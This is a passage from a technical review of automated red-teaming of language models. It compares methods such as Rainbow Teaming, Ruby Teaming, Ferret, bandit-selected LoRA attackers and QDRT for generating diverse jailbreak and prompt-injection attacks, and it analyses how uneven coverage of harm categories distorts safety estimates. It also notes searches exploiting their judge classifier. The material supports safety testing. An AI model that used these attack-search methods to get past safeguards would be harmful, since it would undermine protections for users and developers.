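One likely reason is that Tava's target got less retraining. Each of its updates used at most 64 attacks and 32 harmless requests and took about 12 steps, while Yun and colleagues' updates took 200 steps with batches of 1,024. Tava's target did learn its small training sets. In each of the last five updates, it favoured the intended response (a refusal for attacks, a helpful answer for harmless requests) more strongly than the original model did on all 20 of the training pairs checked. Yet most new attacks still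 succeeded at the end, so the training hadn't generalised well enough, even to new attacks in a familiar style.

The other main difference is that the method resets the attacker's parameters. In ordinary co-training, the attacker keeps its parameters and can respond to each update of the target with a small variation on its current attacks. As long as such variations work, it doesn't need to find another harm category. If the target trains only on recent attacks, it may also forget how to refuse older ones, and the attacker can return to them. Yun and colleagues' permanent collection of attacks reduces that risk.

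Some co-training preserves variety. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model plays both attacker and target. When only the attacker learned, its attacks converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even though they started from 1,000 different seed prompts. With self-play, its attacks stayed spread over more subjects. The attacker was never reset, so a reset isn't essential in every set-up. Retraining a separate target as heavily as Yun and colleagues did, without resetting the attacker's parameters or buffer, would show how much the reset contributes.

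## Keeping the best attack found in every category and style

Retraining the target removes the easy category's advantage, but it also changes the model under test. Quality-diversity search leaves the target unchanged. It sorts attacks into a grid of cells and keeps the best one found in each, so a weak attack in a hard category isn't discarded in favor of a stronger one in an easy category.

The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses the features that define the grid, and the algorithm looks for the highest-scoring solution in each cell. It starts from some random solutions, then repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, changes it a little, scores the result and works out which cell the result belongs in. The new solution takes that cell if the cell is empty or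 holds a lower-scoring solution.

### One cycle of Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use this kind of search to attack language models. Their grid crosses ten harm categories with ten attack styles and holds one prompt per cell. A language model called the mutator rewrites prompts, and another acts as judge. Each cycle has five steps:

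1. The program picks a stored prompt, with every prompt equally likely.
2. It picks a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompt does poorly.
3. The mutator rewrites the prompt to fit the new category, then again to fit the new style. The program drops the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. The judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. If it finds the new answer more harmful, the new prompt takes the cell.

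Ordinary MAP-Elites sorts a solution into a cell after creating it, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons: a classifier might sort prompts wrongly, mutation without a target cell might miss whole categories, and choosing first lets the search avoid spending time on cells that already hold effective prompts.

*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives a formula for step 2. The probability of aiming for a cell is proportional to exp((1 − z)/T), where z is the score of the cell's current prompt and T is a constant set to 0.1. In Rainbow Teaming, z is a safety classifier's probability that the answer is unsafe. This score affects only which cell the search aims for, because the judge decides which prompt to keep.

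### A worked example

Suppose a grid has three categories and three styles, and its first prompts have these invented scores:

| | Plain request | Role play | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fraud | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Hate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The next table shows five cycles. For simplicity, a new attack replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher. The last column shows the result for a search that keeps only its single best attack, which has a score of 0.7 at the start.

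| Stored prompt | Cell aimed for | Old score | New score | Grid | Single-best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, role play | Hate, role play | 0.1 | 0.3 | Replaces | Discards |
| Hate, role play | Hate, slang | 0.0 | 0.2 | Replaces | Discards |
| Fraud, role play | Fraud, plain | 0.2 | 0.1 | Discards | Discards |
| Privacy, plain | Privacy, slang | 0.3 | 0.8 | Replaces | Replaces |
| Hate, slang | Hate, plain | 0.1 | 0.6 | Replaces | Discards |

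The single-best search ends with one privacy attack. The grid also holds a hate attack that scores 0.6, above a cut-off of 0.5. That attack descends from two failed hate prompts, which a search that discards failures would have lost. Fraud still has no working attack, although all three of its cells contain prompts.

In the starting grid, the formula for step 2 selects the hate and slang cell 43% of the time and the privacy and role play cell about once in 2,500 cycles. Samvelyan and colleagues' pseudocode uses exp(z/T) instead, which contradicts their description. A tester who copied it would aim 96% of attempts at privacy, causing the collapse that the grid is meant to prevent.

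### Rainbow Teaming's results

After 2,000 cycles against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew an unsafe answer. Against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. Each stored prompt fills one cell of the grid, and each cell had an average of 320 or 640 attempts, because every cycle handled a batch of 16 or 32 prompts (the paper gives both numbers). The percentages therefore measure how much of the grid a long search can fill, and are little evidence of how often the target fails.

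Moving attacks between categories helped. Samvelyan and colleagues tried one search that ignored the stored prompts and another that rewrote each prompt only within its own cell, and both did worse.

Removing the check for similar wording raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells. A grid can therefore be full of working attacks and still suffer from style collapse. This fits the more general observation in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) that the best solutions in different cells tend to have a lot in common. Even with the check, near-copies could still arise along separate lines of descent, because it compares each prompt only with the one it came from.

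A cell for a broad category is easier to fill than one for a specific harm. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the search on 100 specific behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with ten prompts for each. Even with four answers to every prompt, the attacks succeeded on only seven behaviours according to the benchmark's classifier, and on 41 according to Llama Guard.

They also trained Llama 2 7B to refuse the stored prompts from 12 grids, and its failure rate on prompts from three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. But a new search against the retrained model succeeded in 39% of cells.

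### Ruby Teaming and Ferret

Ruby Teaming adds a memory to each cell, which stores the last three prompts that became the cell's best attack and a language model's critique of each. The mutator reads these before writing the next prompt. Toh and colleagues used 11 categories and ten styles, with Llama 2 7B as the target. Ruby Teaming found working attacks in 74% of cells, compared with 54% for their version of Rainbow Teaming. They couldn't reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results, and they believe the main reason is that their mutator was a tenth of the size.

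The gains were uneven. The number of cells with a working attack rose from zero to seven out of ten for specialised advice and from three to nine for privacy, but stayed at four for violent crimes. Neither method found a working attack for child sexual exploitation. Rainbow Teaming's successes scored 0.87 on Simpson's diversity index (1 minus the concentration index), close to the maximum of 0.91 for 11 categories, even though two categories had no working attack.

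*Ferret* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025) has the mutator write several candidates per cycle. A classifier drops those that don't fit the intended category, and a scoring model picks the best of the rest. The table gives the share of cells with a working attack on Llama 2 7B, first counting only harm in the cell's own category and then counting any harm.

| Search | Harm in the cell's category (Llama Guard 2) | Any harm (GPT-4) |
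|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% |
| Rainbow Teaming with the category filter | 89% | 81% |
| Ferret with a trained scoring model | 95% | 95% |

Pala and colleagues report a 46-point improvement over Rainbow Teaming, but the filter alone accounts for 40 of those points. Llama Guard 2 was both the filter and the evaluator, which probably inflates the gain.

The first row is the most informative about category collapse. Nearly every cell held a successful attack, but about half of the attacks seem to have produced a harm outside their assigned category. In the violent crimes row, GPT-4 rated 90% of the answers unsafe, while Llama Guard 2 placed none of them in that category. A stricter classifier can't fully explain this gap, because adding the filter raised one rate and lowered the other. In the original Rainbow Teaming experiments, which used the larger mutator, the two kinds of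 rate were close, at 95% and 92%. Small mutators therefore seem more likely to produce attacks outside the category they are given.

Ferret also reached a 90% success rate in 299 minutes, compared with 352 for Rainbow Teaming with the filter. When Llama Guard 2 also did the scoring, the success rate was 100% as measured by Llama Guard 2 but only 78% as measured by GPT-4, a sign that the search was exploiting the classifier.

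### Evolving named strategies

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves a short description of each attack instead of its text. The description names a strategy, such as role play or a hypothetical, and a way of encoding the message. A template then turns the description into a prompt. Six strategies, six encodings and six bands of prompt length make 216 cells.

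The search ran for up to 30 generations of 30 attacks against each of four models and filled 36 cells. The best score was 1.0 on Devstral, a small coding model without dedicated safety training, and 0.8 on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no attack scored above 0.4, the score for an ambiguous answer. When every cell holds the same score, the search has no basis for choosing which attacks to develop. Mitra accepts that a search with a larger budget might have found more.

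Readable descriptions make it easy to see which combinations a model is weak against, but this study can't show whether the method finds different kinds of harm. The grid has no axis for harm category, and every attack contained the same generic request for something harmful. The judge only looked for refusal phrases, so it can't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one that doesn't refuse. It misclassified about 12% of the 50 answers that Mitra checked.

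### Species instead of cells

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) group similar prompts into "species" instead of using a fixed grid. Their program usually recombines prompts from the same species, so that a single successful lineage doesn't take over. It stops using a species' prompts for recombination once that species has gone seven generations without improving.

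They compared two measures of similarity, embedding distance and a model that predicts whether one text implies the other. They also compared two rules for grouping prompts into species. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close to that species' best member. Under the chain rule, being close to other members can be enough, so a series of small steps can link very different prompts. Each set-up had ten runs of 2,000 prompts, and the table gives medians.

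| Similarity | Grouping rule | Average score of the top 50 prompts | Species | Grouped prompts in the largest species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 0.69 | 89 | 4% |
| Embedding | Chain | 0.80 | 55 | 20.5% |
| Implication | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 | 7% |
| Implication | Chain | 0.80 | 2 | 99.5% |
| None | None | 0.60 | – | – |

With implication and the chain rule, the population collapsed into essentially one species but still matched the highest score, so the collapse didn't show in the score. Of its 70 ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9, 34 traced back to a single starting prompt about one kind of database attack. With embeddings and the chain rule, the 21 species that reached the same level covered 20 different topics.

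The chain rule's score advantage is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the difference include zero under both similarity measures. The top prompts became more alike over time in every set-up, whichever rule was used.

Speciation removes the need for a list of categories, but the choice of similarity measure and grouping rule decides what counts as different. In a test on 3,139 earlier prompts, implication with the chain rule put 80.6% of grouped prompts in a species dominated by other topics, compared with 1.7% for embeddings with the same rule. The experiment also scored attacks only by a moderation classifier's rating for illicit content, so prompts that drew out most other harms, such as hate speech, would have scored low. All runs started from the same 50 prompts, and the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks and answered them.

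### Does a grid prevent collapse?

A grid has cells for every category, but the search may not find a working attack in each. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares MAP-Elites with PAIR, a method that repeatedly refines a prompt using the target's answers. Against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR reached 395 of 625 cells and MAP-Elites reached 227. But MAP-Elites found 146 cells with a score above 0.5, the study's threshold for a vulnerability, while PAIR found 73. Against GPT-5-Mini, neither method scored above 0.5 in any cell, even after 15,000 queries. *T-MAP* (2026), which searches a grid of risks and styles for attacks on agents, warns that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity. It also checks how diverse the agents' actions are, and how much the prompts vary in wording and meaning.

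The search can also favour some cells over others. Mitra chooses each parent by tournament, drawing three stored attacks and keeping the best. The best third of the stored attacks therefore supplies about 70% of parents, compared with a third under uniform selection. Each strategy had 36 cells available, but hypotheticals and multi-turn framings made up 59% of the occupied cells and appeals to authority only 9%. Mitra didn't test uniform selection, so the tournament may not be the cause of this imbalance.

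Rainbow Teaming's formula instead favours hard cells. If 90 cells score 0.95 and ten score zero, over 99.9% of attempts go to those ten. Those attempts may fail because of the mutator, so their failure isn't strong evidence that the target is safe. Toh and colleagues found no working attack for child sexual exploitation. With the same target and mutator, but using the category filter, Pala and colleagues found working attacks in eight of ten cells.

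Scoring rules can put attacks in the wrong cell even when the prompt starts from the right category. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses a grid of six strategies, six encodings and seven harm categories. A harmful answer that has nothing to do with the request scores 0.7, the threshold for success, so an attack can count as a success for cybercrime if the model replies with an insult. The success rate covers only the stored attacks, so empty cells don't lower it.

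A grid built from a fixed list of categories misses harms that aren't on the list. Rainbow Teaming's ten categories include fraud, terrorism and self-harm but not privacy, so its grid has no row for the weakness in this report's opening example. Samvelyan and colleagues name the fixed list as a limitation. Each cell also keeps only one attack, so within a broad category such as non-violent crimes, a strong attack about theft keeps out a weaker one about money laundering in the same style.

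### What a search costs

MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, as Vassiliades and Mouret note. One cycle of Rainbow Teaming makes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, or 14,000 calls over 2,000 cycles. With 16 prompts per call, the models process about 2,240 inputs for each of the 100 prompts in the final grid. A run typically took around two days on a cluster of A100 chips.

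Training an attacker also takes a lot of compute, but once trained, it can write new attacks without a new search. A tester who wants 1,000 more privacy attacks can generate them with a goal-conditioned attacker like the one Beutel and colleagues trained. With Rainbow Teaming, the tester would need more runs, a larger grid or prompts saved from earlier cycles.

To get more attacks from a finished grid, Toh and colleagues had GPT-4 write variations on their 81 working prompts, and 61% of the 271 new prompts worked. The success rate ranged from 20% for sexual content to 89% for specialised advice. The category with no working attack gained none, so the gaps in the grid remained.

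A finished grid may also be of little use against another model. Prompts that Rainbow Teaming found against Llama 2 7B worked on Mistral 7B 64% of the time, but prompts found against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. A tester who moves to a better-defended target should therefore expect to run a new search, and a trained attacker may likewise need retraining.

A grid is the better choice for a tester who needs one strong example per cell and has the resources to run the search, while a trained attacker makes more sense for producing thousands of attacks. Testers can also combine the two by training attackers to fill a grid, as Wang and colleagues do.

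## One attacker for all categories or several specialists

A tester can train one attacker to try to cover the whole grid of harms and styles, or train a specialist for each category with its own budget of attempts. The tester can let a single attacker choose its own goals, as the collapsed attacker in the opening example did, or assign it a balanced mix.

| Arrangement | Who sets the attempts per category | What passes between categories | Collapse that remains |
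|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, free choice of goals | The attacker | Skill, interference and budget | Categories and styles |
| One goal-conditioned attacker, balanced mix | The tester | Skill and interference | Styles, and categories if the reward tolerates drift |
| Specialists with separate budgets | The tester | Nothing | Styles and subtopics within each category |

Skill shared across categories matters most in the hard ones. At a 2% success rate, as calculated earlier, the attacker learns nothing from 72% of groups of 16, because every attempt in them fails. If a framing it learned on fraud raises its success rate on hate from 2% to 10%, only 19% of groups fail entirely. A specialist in hate would have to discover that framing from its own rare successes.

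Sharing one attacker across categories also causes interference. Training on fraud can undo something the attacker learned about hate, and the easier categories influence the attacker most. Specialists avoid this but may waste some of their attempts. If three specialists get 10,000 attempts each and the one in the easy category stops improving after 2,000, its other 8,000 do little good, while the specialist in the hard category may still need more.

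### A reward for each goal

An attacker with many goals needs a judge that can recognise success on each of them. Beutel and colleagues used a language model to write the goals, or extract them from a collection of human attacks, and to produce a criterion for each. Another model estimated the probability that the target's response met the criterion, which was used as the goal score.

In their jailbreak experiments, the reward for success was the average of the goal score and a score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The attacker was about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The moderation classifier flagged the responses to 89% of attacks, but only 15% of attacks achieved their assigned goal, and only 3% did for versions that made several attempts in sequence. Counting attempts by assigned goal would have made the attacks look evenly spread when they were not.

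Averaging the two scores rewards this drift. An attack that is unrelated to its goal but gets a moderation score of 0.95 receives a reward of 0.475. If a faithful attack receives 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, it must work 47.5% of the time to match that on average. If the two scores were multiplied instead, the unrelated attack would receive 0, and a faithful attack that worked only 10% of the time would average 0.1. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an option but give no results for it.

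In prompt injection, the goal score was the only measure of success, and the attacker kept to its goals much better. It achieved 32% of goals it had not seen in training, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

To counter style collapse, Beutel and colleagues have the attacker make several attempts at each goal and reward it more the further a new attempt is from the closest earlier one. Distances between ordinary embeddings would mostly reflect subject, so they take the embeddings of the example attacks for all goals in a batch, find the directions these span, and remove those directions from each attack's embedding. The remainder should mostly reflect style.

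| Attacker | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style diversity | Injection success | Injection style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.67 | 2% | 0.78 |
| Moderation reward only | 96% | 0.05 | – | – |
| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.21 | – | – |
| Goal rewards | 89% | 0.31 | 32% | 0.56 |
| Goal rewards, several attempts | 86% | 0.38 | 42% | 0.50 |
| Goal rewards, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.48 | 35% | 0.62 |

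A jailbreak counts as successful here if the moderation classifier flagged the response. The last two rows show that the style reward raised style diversity by 0.10 in one task and 0.12 in the other, and lowered jailbreak success by seven percentage points in both. Each method had three training runs, and style diversity varied between runs by as much as these gains, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

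### A general-purpose attacker

Beutel and colleagues' test goals resembled their training goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, NVIDIA researchers tested whether an attacker's skill carries over to different kinds of goals. They trained one 8-billion-parameter attacker on 15 goals and tested it on six others, including malware and code that imports nonexistent software packages. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples and ways to disguise the request. For the training goals, it also wrote yes-or-no questions for judging success.

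Training raised the success rate from 34% to 85% on the trained goals, but only from 21% to 29% on the held-out ones. The two gains can't be compared directly, because a language model judged success on the trained goals and pattern-matching programs judged it on the held-out ones. On some held-out goals, neither the trained nor the untrained attacker succeeded, because the larger model had altered the goal when writing examples. Success on other held-out goals peaked before training ended, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting to the trained goals. Skill therefore carries over, but probably much less between dissimilar harms than between similar ones.

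The training goals are also spread unevenly across types of harm. Twelve of the 15 concern abusive, threatening or sexual language, with separate entries for insults, bullying, slurs and ethnic slurs. Even if every goal got the same number of attempts, 80% of training would go to that one broad area.

The diversity reward helped in one set-up and failed in another. With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, and one pass through the training data, the reward slightly lowered the attacker's success on trained goals but raised it on held-out ones. Successful attacks also became more varied than those of the untrained model. The set-up that had worked best without the reward used Gemma-3-12b as target and judge, and three passes. With the reward added, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on trained goals. The researchers gave success and diversity equal weight and did not have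 enough compute to try other weights.

This reward's design may also be at fault. It compares each attack with a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model, not with the attacker's other recent attacks, so an attacker that finds one unusual attack can earn the same diversity reward each time it repeats that attack.

### One attacker against many targets

Wallace and colleagues varied the targets as well as the goals. They started their attacker, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a population of models that were learning to resist it. An attacker with only one target can do well with one reliable attack. If the targets resist different kinds of attack, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to learn each target's weaknesses.

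The imperfect transfer of attacks mentioned earlier, which came from a run against nine frozen targets, fits this explanation. Wallace and colleagues also found that training only the attacker made it do worse against unfamiliar targets and more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. However, they don't report diversity measurements comparing one target with many, and they judged the final attacker's diversity by reading its attacks.

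GPT-Red can also apply what it learns from one goal to the next. In a test with ten data-theft tasks it had not trained on, it chose which task to attack next and could use what it had learned on earlier ones. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easy tasks but then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. Free choice of goals did not cause collapse here, perhaps because the attacker had little to gain from breaking the same task twice.

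All these results concern prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, which covered self-harm, illicit advice and biological, chemical and cyber risks. Wallace and colleagues don't break down its success by harm category. A population of targets may not prevent category collapse. If every target fails most easily on privacy, an attacker that can choose its harms will still favour privacy.

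### Ten specialists and a bandit

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten specialists, one for each attack style in Rainbow Teaming. Each specialist is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared, frozen model. Training rewarded an adapter when Llama Guard classified its prompt as unsafe, whether or not any target model would have answered it. Adding an eleventh style would take one more adapter and leave the other ten unchanged, but the amount of training grows with the number of styles.

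When attacking a target, the system picks one style's adapter for each attempt with a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of attempts among options whose success rates are unknown. Ziakas and colleagues tried two such algorithms. The ε-greedy rule uses the style with the best success rate so far in 90% of attempts and a random style in the rest. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds √(2 ln t / n) to each style's success rate, where t is the total number of attempts and n is the number made in that style, and uses the style with the highest sum. The added term is larger for styles with fewer attempts, so UCB returns to styles it has rarely tried.

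| Target | Style ε-greedy used most | Its share under ε-greedy | Its share under UCB | Style UCB used most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hypotheticals | 75.7% | 17.2% | Hypotheticals (17.2%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Uncommon dialects | 71.3% | 10.3% | Historical scenarios (34.7%) |
| GPT-4o mini | Uncommon dialects | 45.6% | 11.1% | Historical scenarios (22.7%) |
| GPT-4o | Slang | 45.8% | 7.3% | Historical scenarios (23.7%) |

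On Llama-3.1-8B, the effective number of styles was 2.7 under ε-greedy and 9.1 under UCB, so having ten equally available specialists did not by itself keep the attacks varied.

Ziakas and colleagues suggest using these shares to diagnose each model's weaknesses, but the two rules favoured different styles on three of the four targets. If slang had worked best on GPT-4o, UCB should have used it far more than 7% of the time. More likely, slang did well in a few early attempts and ε-greedy kept choosing it.

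Concentrating on a few styles also raised the success rate only slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, 55.8% of first attempts succeeded when the system chose adapters at random, compared with 58.7% under ε-greedy, a difference of three successes on the 104 test instructions. The effective number of styles fell from about 9.5 with random choice to 4.7 with ε-greedy. It was 2.7 in the test that allowed ten attempts per instruction, which suggests that the concentration grows as the bandit makes more attempts.

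Spreading attempts can raise the success rate per goal. On GPT-4o, ε-greedy succeeded on the first attempt for 36.6% of instructions and UCB for 29.8%, but within ten attempts UCB had succeeded on 93.3% and ε-greedy on 85.6%. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, so some of these successes may be harmless answers.

### Why following success brings concentration back

A bandit that chose among harm categories would have the same problem. Suppose its success rates are 60% in an easy category, 20% in a medium one and 2% in a hard one, as before. Once ε-greedy has identified the easy category, it makes 93% of its attempts there and about 3% in each of the others.

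UCB is fairer only at first. If its estimates are accurate, the hard category gets about 28 of the first 1,000 attempts but only about 19 of the next 9,000. This happens because the term that favors rarely tried options grows with the logarithm of the total number of attempts, and so ever more slowly. UCB is meant to behave this way, since its purpose is to collect as many successes as possible.

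Using specialists keeps hard categories from being neglected only if the tester fixes how many attempts each specialist makes. A bandit algorithm can still help choose attack styles within a category.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, use a bandit to choose harms and tactics together. The combinations come from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics collected from public sources, and an ordinary language model turns each combination into an attack. For every attempt, the system draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network predicts how likely each is to succeed. The system adds random noise to each prediction, more where the network is less certain, and uses the combination with the highest resulting score. The "subtle" setting adds more noise, so it explores more than the "aggressive" setting, which relies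 more on the predictions. The table gives success rates over 10,000 attempts.

| Target | Random combinations | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, the subtle setting gives broad coverage, while the aggressive one concentrates attempts where successes accumulate. Only the aggressive setting more than doubled the success rate of random combination, though the article attributes that gain to the system as a whole. The subtle setting raised the rate by 35% to 77%. A tester who wants the larger gain therefore has to accept more concentration.

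Zymet and colleagues block any combination that has already succeeded, but a request that worked with one tactic can still be tried with any of 13,310 others. Drawing the candidates at random doesn't guarantee variety either. Even a category with only 1% of the requests would appear among the 500 candidates 99% of the time, and if the network rated it highest, nearly every attempt could go to that category.

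Help Net Security reports that the successful requests against Llama-3-70B fell into 14 clusters, including fraud, privacy violations and medical misinformation. Because the clusters contain only successes, they can't show which harms the system neglected.

### Specialists that share every harm category

In Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT), Wang and colleagues assign attempts without regard to success. They divide the grid of 14 harm categories and 11 attack styles described earlier among several attackers, four by default, and each attacker draws cells only from its own part.

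The reward is the product of three probabilities: that the response is unsafe, that it belongs to the assigned category, and that the prompt has the assigned style. Suppose the assigned category is hate and the assigned style is role play. A prompt that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 gets a reward of 0.65. A role-play prompt about privacy might score 0.99 for harm but only 0.02 for the hate category, so its reward would be about 0.02. The attacker therefore gets little reward for drifting to an easier harm, whereas drifting was rewarded when Beutel and colleagues averaged their scores.

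In hard cells, the product gives the attacker almost no reason to stay on its goal before it finds a prompt that works. A faithful hate prompt that the target refuses might score 0.02 for harm and earn a reward of 0.01, about as little as the stray privacy prompt.

QDRT compensates by keeping a separate store of earlier prompts for each cell. A new prompt goes into the cell the judges assign it to, even if the attacker was aiming for another, so a miss can still provide training material. When a cell's store is full, a new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring one if it scores higher. About half of the training examples come from these stores. Stronger privacy prompts can't displace a rare successful hate prompt, as they could in the single buffer of an ordinary GFlowNet.

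Wang and colleagues divide the grid by style because they expect a style to transfer easily from one harm to another. Each of the four attackers handles two or three styles and all 14 harm categories. Every 400 training steps, the system samples prompts from each attacker and counts how many use each style. The attackers then take turns, each receiving the unassigned style it writes most often, until every style has an attacker, including styles that none of them writes much. The assignment doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed, so hard styles still get attempts.

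These attackers specialise in styles rather than harm categories, so privacy and hate still share the same parameters. This lets skills transfer between the two categories but also causes interference.

### What each part of QDRT contributes

Wang and colleagues tested partial versions of QDRT on three small targets. Several attackers trained with the plain GFlowNet loss, without assigned cells, had higher coverage and QD-Scores than a single GFlowNet, perhaps only because separate training runs settle on different attacks. Adding the per-cell stores improved the results further, and assigning cells improved them again, even at random. The complete method, which reassigns styles during training, did best.

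The main comparison used three larger targets. In the table, "score" is the average harm score of the prompts kept, calculated by dividing the QD-Score by the number of occupied cells. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a reward for harm and a KL penalty. The first two rows show attackers trained only to imitate example attacks.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B coverage | Llama-3.1-8B score | Gemma-2-9B coverage | Gemma-2-9B score | Qwen2.5-7B coverage | Qwen2.5-7B score |
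|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 60% | 0.56 | 69% | 0.49 | 73% | 0.71 |
| Imitation with assigned cells | 75% | 0.55 | 83% | 0.52 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 0.52 | 66% | 0.52 | 46% | 0.85 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 0.51 | 82% | 0.59 | 54% | 0.78 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 0.72 | 58% | 0.72 | 68% | 0.78 |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 0.70 | 75% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.82 |
| QDRT | 96% | 0.69 | 98% | 0.62 | 98% | 0.86 |

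On Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE, GFlowNets and QDRT all average a score of about 0.7 per occupied cell. QDRT's higher QD-Score (102.2, compared with 80.2 for GFlowNets and 64.2 for REINFORCE) therefore comes mostly from filling more cells. But the cells that only QDRT reached are probably harder, so its attacks may still be stronger in the cells that all three methods reached.

REINFORCE started from the attacker in the first row and ended with lower coverage on all three targets, although its average scores rose. One would expect this narrowing from a reward for success alone. Assigning cells raised coverage by 9 to 15 points even before any reinforcement learning, enough to match or exceed the fully trained GFlowNets on every target. QDRT's training begins with this kind of imitation, so some of its breadth comes from a step that takes very little compute.

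Coverage counts a cell even if its best prompt fails. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a total score of 102.2 over about 148 occupied cells, we can be sure only that at least 57 of them hold a prompt scoring above 0.5. The true number is probably much higher, since Wang and colleagues found that QDRT's share of prompts above a threshold fell more slowly than the other methods' as the threshold rose.

The classifier Llama Guard 3 scored harm in both training and the final evaluation, so all three trained attackers could have gained by exploiting its errors. QDRT's reward also included the classifier's category probabilities, which later determined each prompt's place in the grid. Some of QDRT's extra cells may therefore hold prompts that trigger a category label without producing that harm. The relabelling test described earlier doesn't rule this out, because it changed only the style labels.

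### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare one specialist per harm category with a single jointly trained attacker at the same total budget. Wang and colleagues tested QDRT with two, four and eight attackers, but never with one. Against Gemma-2-9B, two attackers already covered 96% of cells, while four and eight each covered 98%. The QD-Score rose from 91.3 with two attackers to 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight. The gain from using eight is hard to interpret, because changing how often four attackers swapped styles moved the score between 87.3 and 93.9. A single attacker with assigned cells and a separate store for each cell might do almost as well as several attackers.

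Ziakas and colleagues argue that one attacker trained on every style would need longer training and would risk forgetting or collapse, but they didn't train one to check. The NVIDIA researchers trained three single-goal attackers before training a shared one. Their malware specialist learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, which satisfied a detector that accepted any code. In the samples the researchers read, the shared attacker made more specific requests. But the specialists' rewards came from detectors like this one and the shared attacker's came from a language model, so the change in reward source could explain the difference.

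A fair test would start all attackers from the same model and give both arrangements the same total number of attempts. With 14 categories and 140,000 attempts, the shared attacker would make 10,000 in each category, and each specialist would make 10,000 in its own. The tester would measure success in every category against a fixed target, using a judge that was not used to compute the reward. The hard categories would be the most informative, because that is where shared skill should help most and interference from easier categories should hurt most.

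Without such a test, one goal-conditioned attacker with a fixed number of attempts per category is the more sensible default. It takes one training run instead of 14, and hard categories can benefit from what it learns on the others. If it rarely succeeds in some category, the tester can copy it and train the copy on that category alone. The copy keeps the skills learned across categories, and training on other categories no longer interferes with it.

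## How uneven coverage distorts per-category safety estimates

A collapsed attacker can still produce a success rate for every category, and the rates alone don't reveal how little evidence lies behind some of them. Suppose an attacker that chose its own harms made 1,000 attempts against one target, with these results:

| Category | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | True rates that fit the result (95% confidence) |
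|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 540 | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| B | 80 | 8 | 10% | 5% to 19% |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 14% |

The pooled rate is 548 out of 1,000, or 54.8%. The equally weighted average of the three category rates is 23.3%. Both are correct, but neither shows how safe the target is in category C.

Several errors can affect these figures, and they push in different directions.

| Source of error | What it affects | Direction |
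|---|---|---|
| Uneven mix of attempts | Pooled rate | Towards the most-attempted category, here upwards |
| Few attempts | Rates in B and C | Either way, though a rate of zero can only be too low |
| Attacker with little practice | Rate in C | Too low |
| Near-duplicate attempts | Range for A | Too narrow |
| Lenient judge | Any category, hard ones most | Too high |

### The mix of attempts

The pooled rate is the average of the category rates, weighted by each category's share of attempts: 0.90 × 60% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 0% = 54.8%. If an attacker with the same category rates made 100 attempts in A and 450 in each of the others, its pooled rate against the same target would be 10.5%. Depending on how attempts are divided among the categories, the pooled rate could be anything from 0% to 60%.

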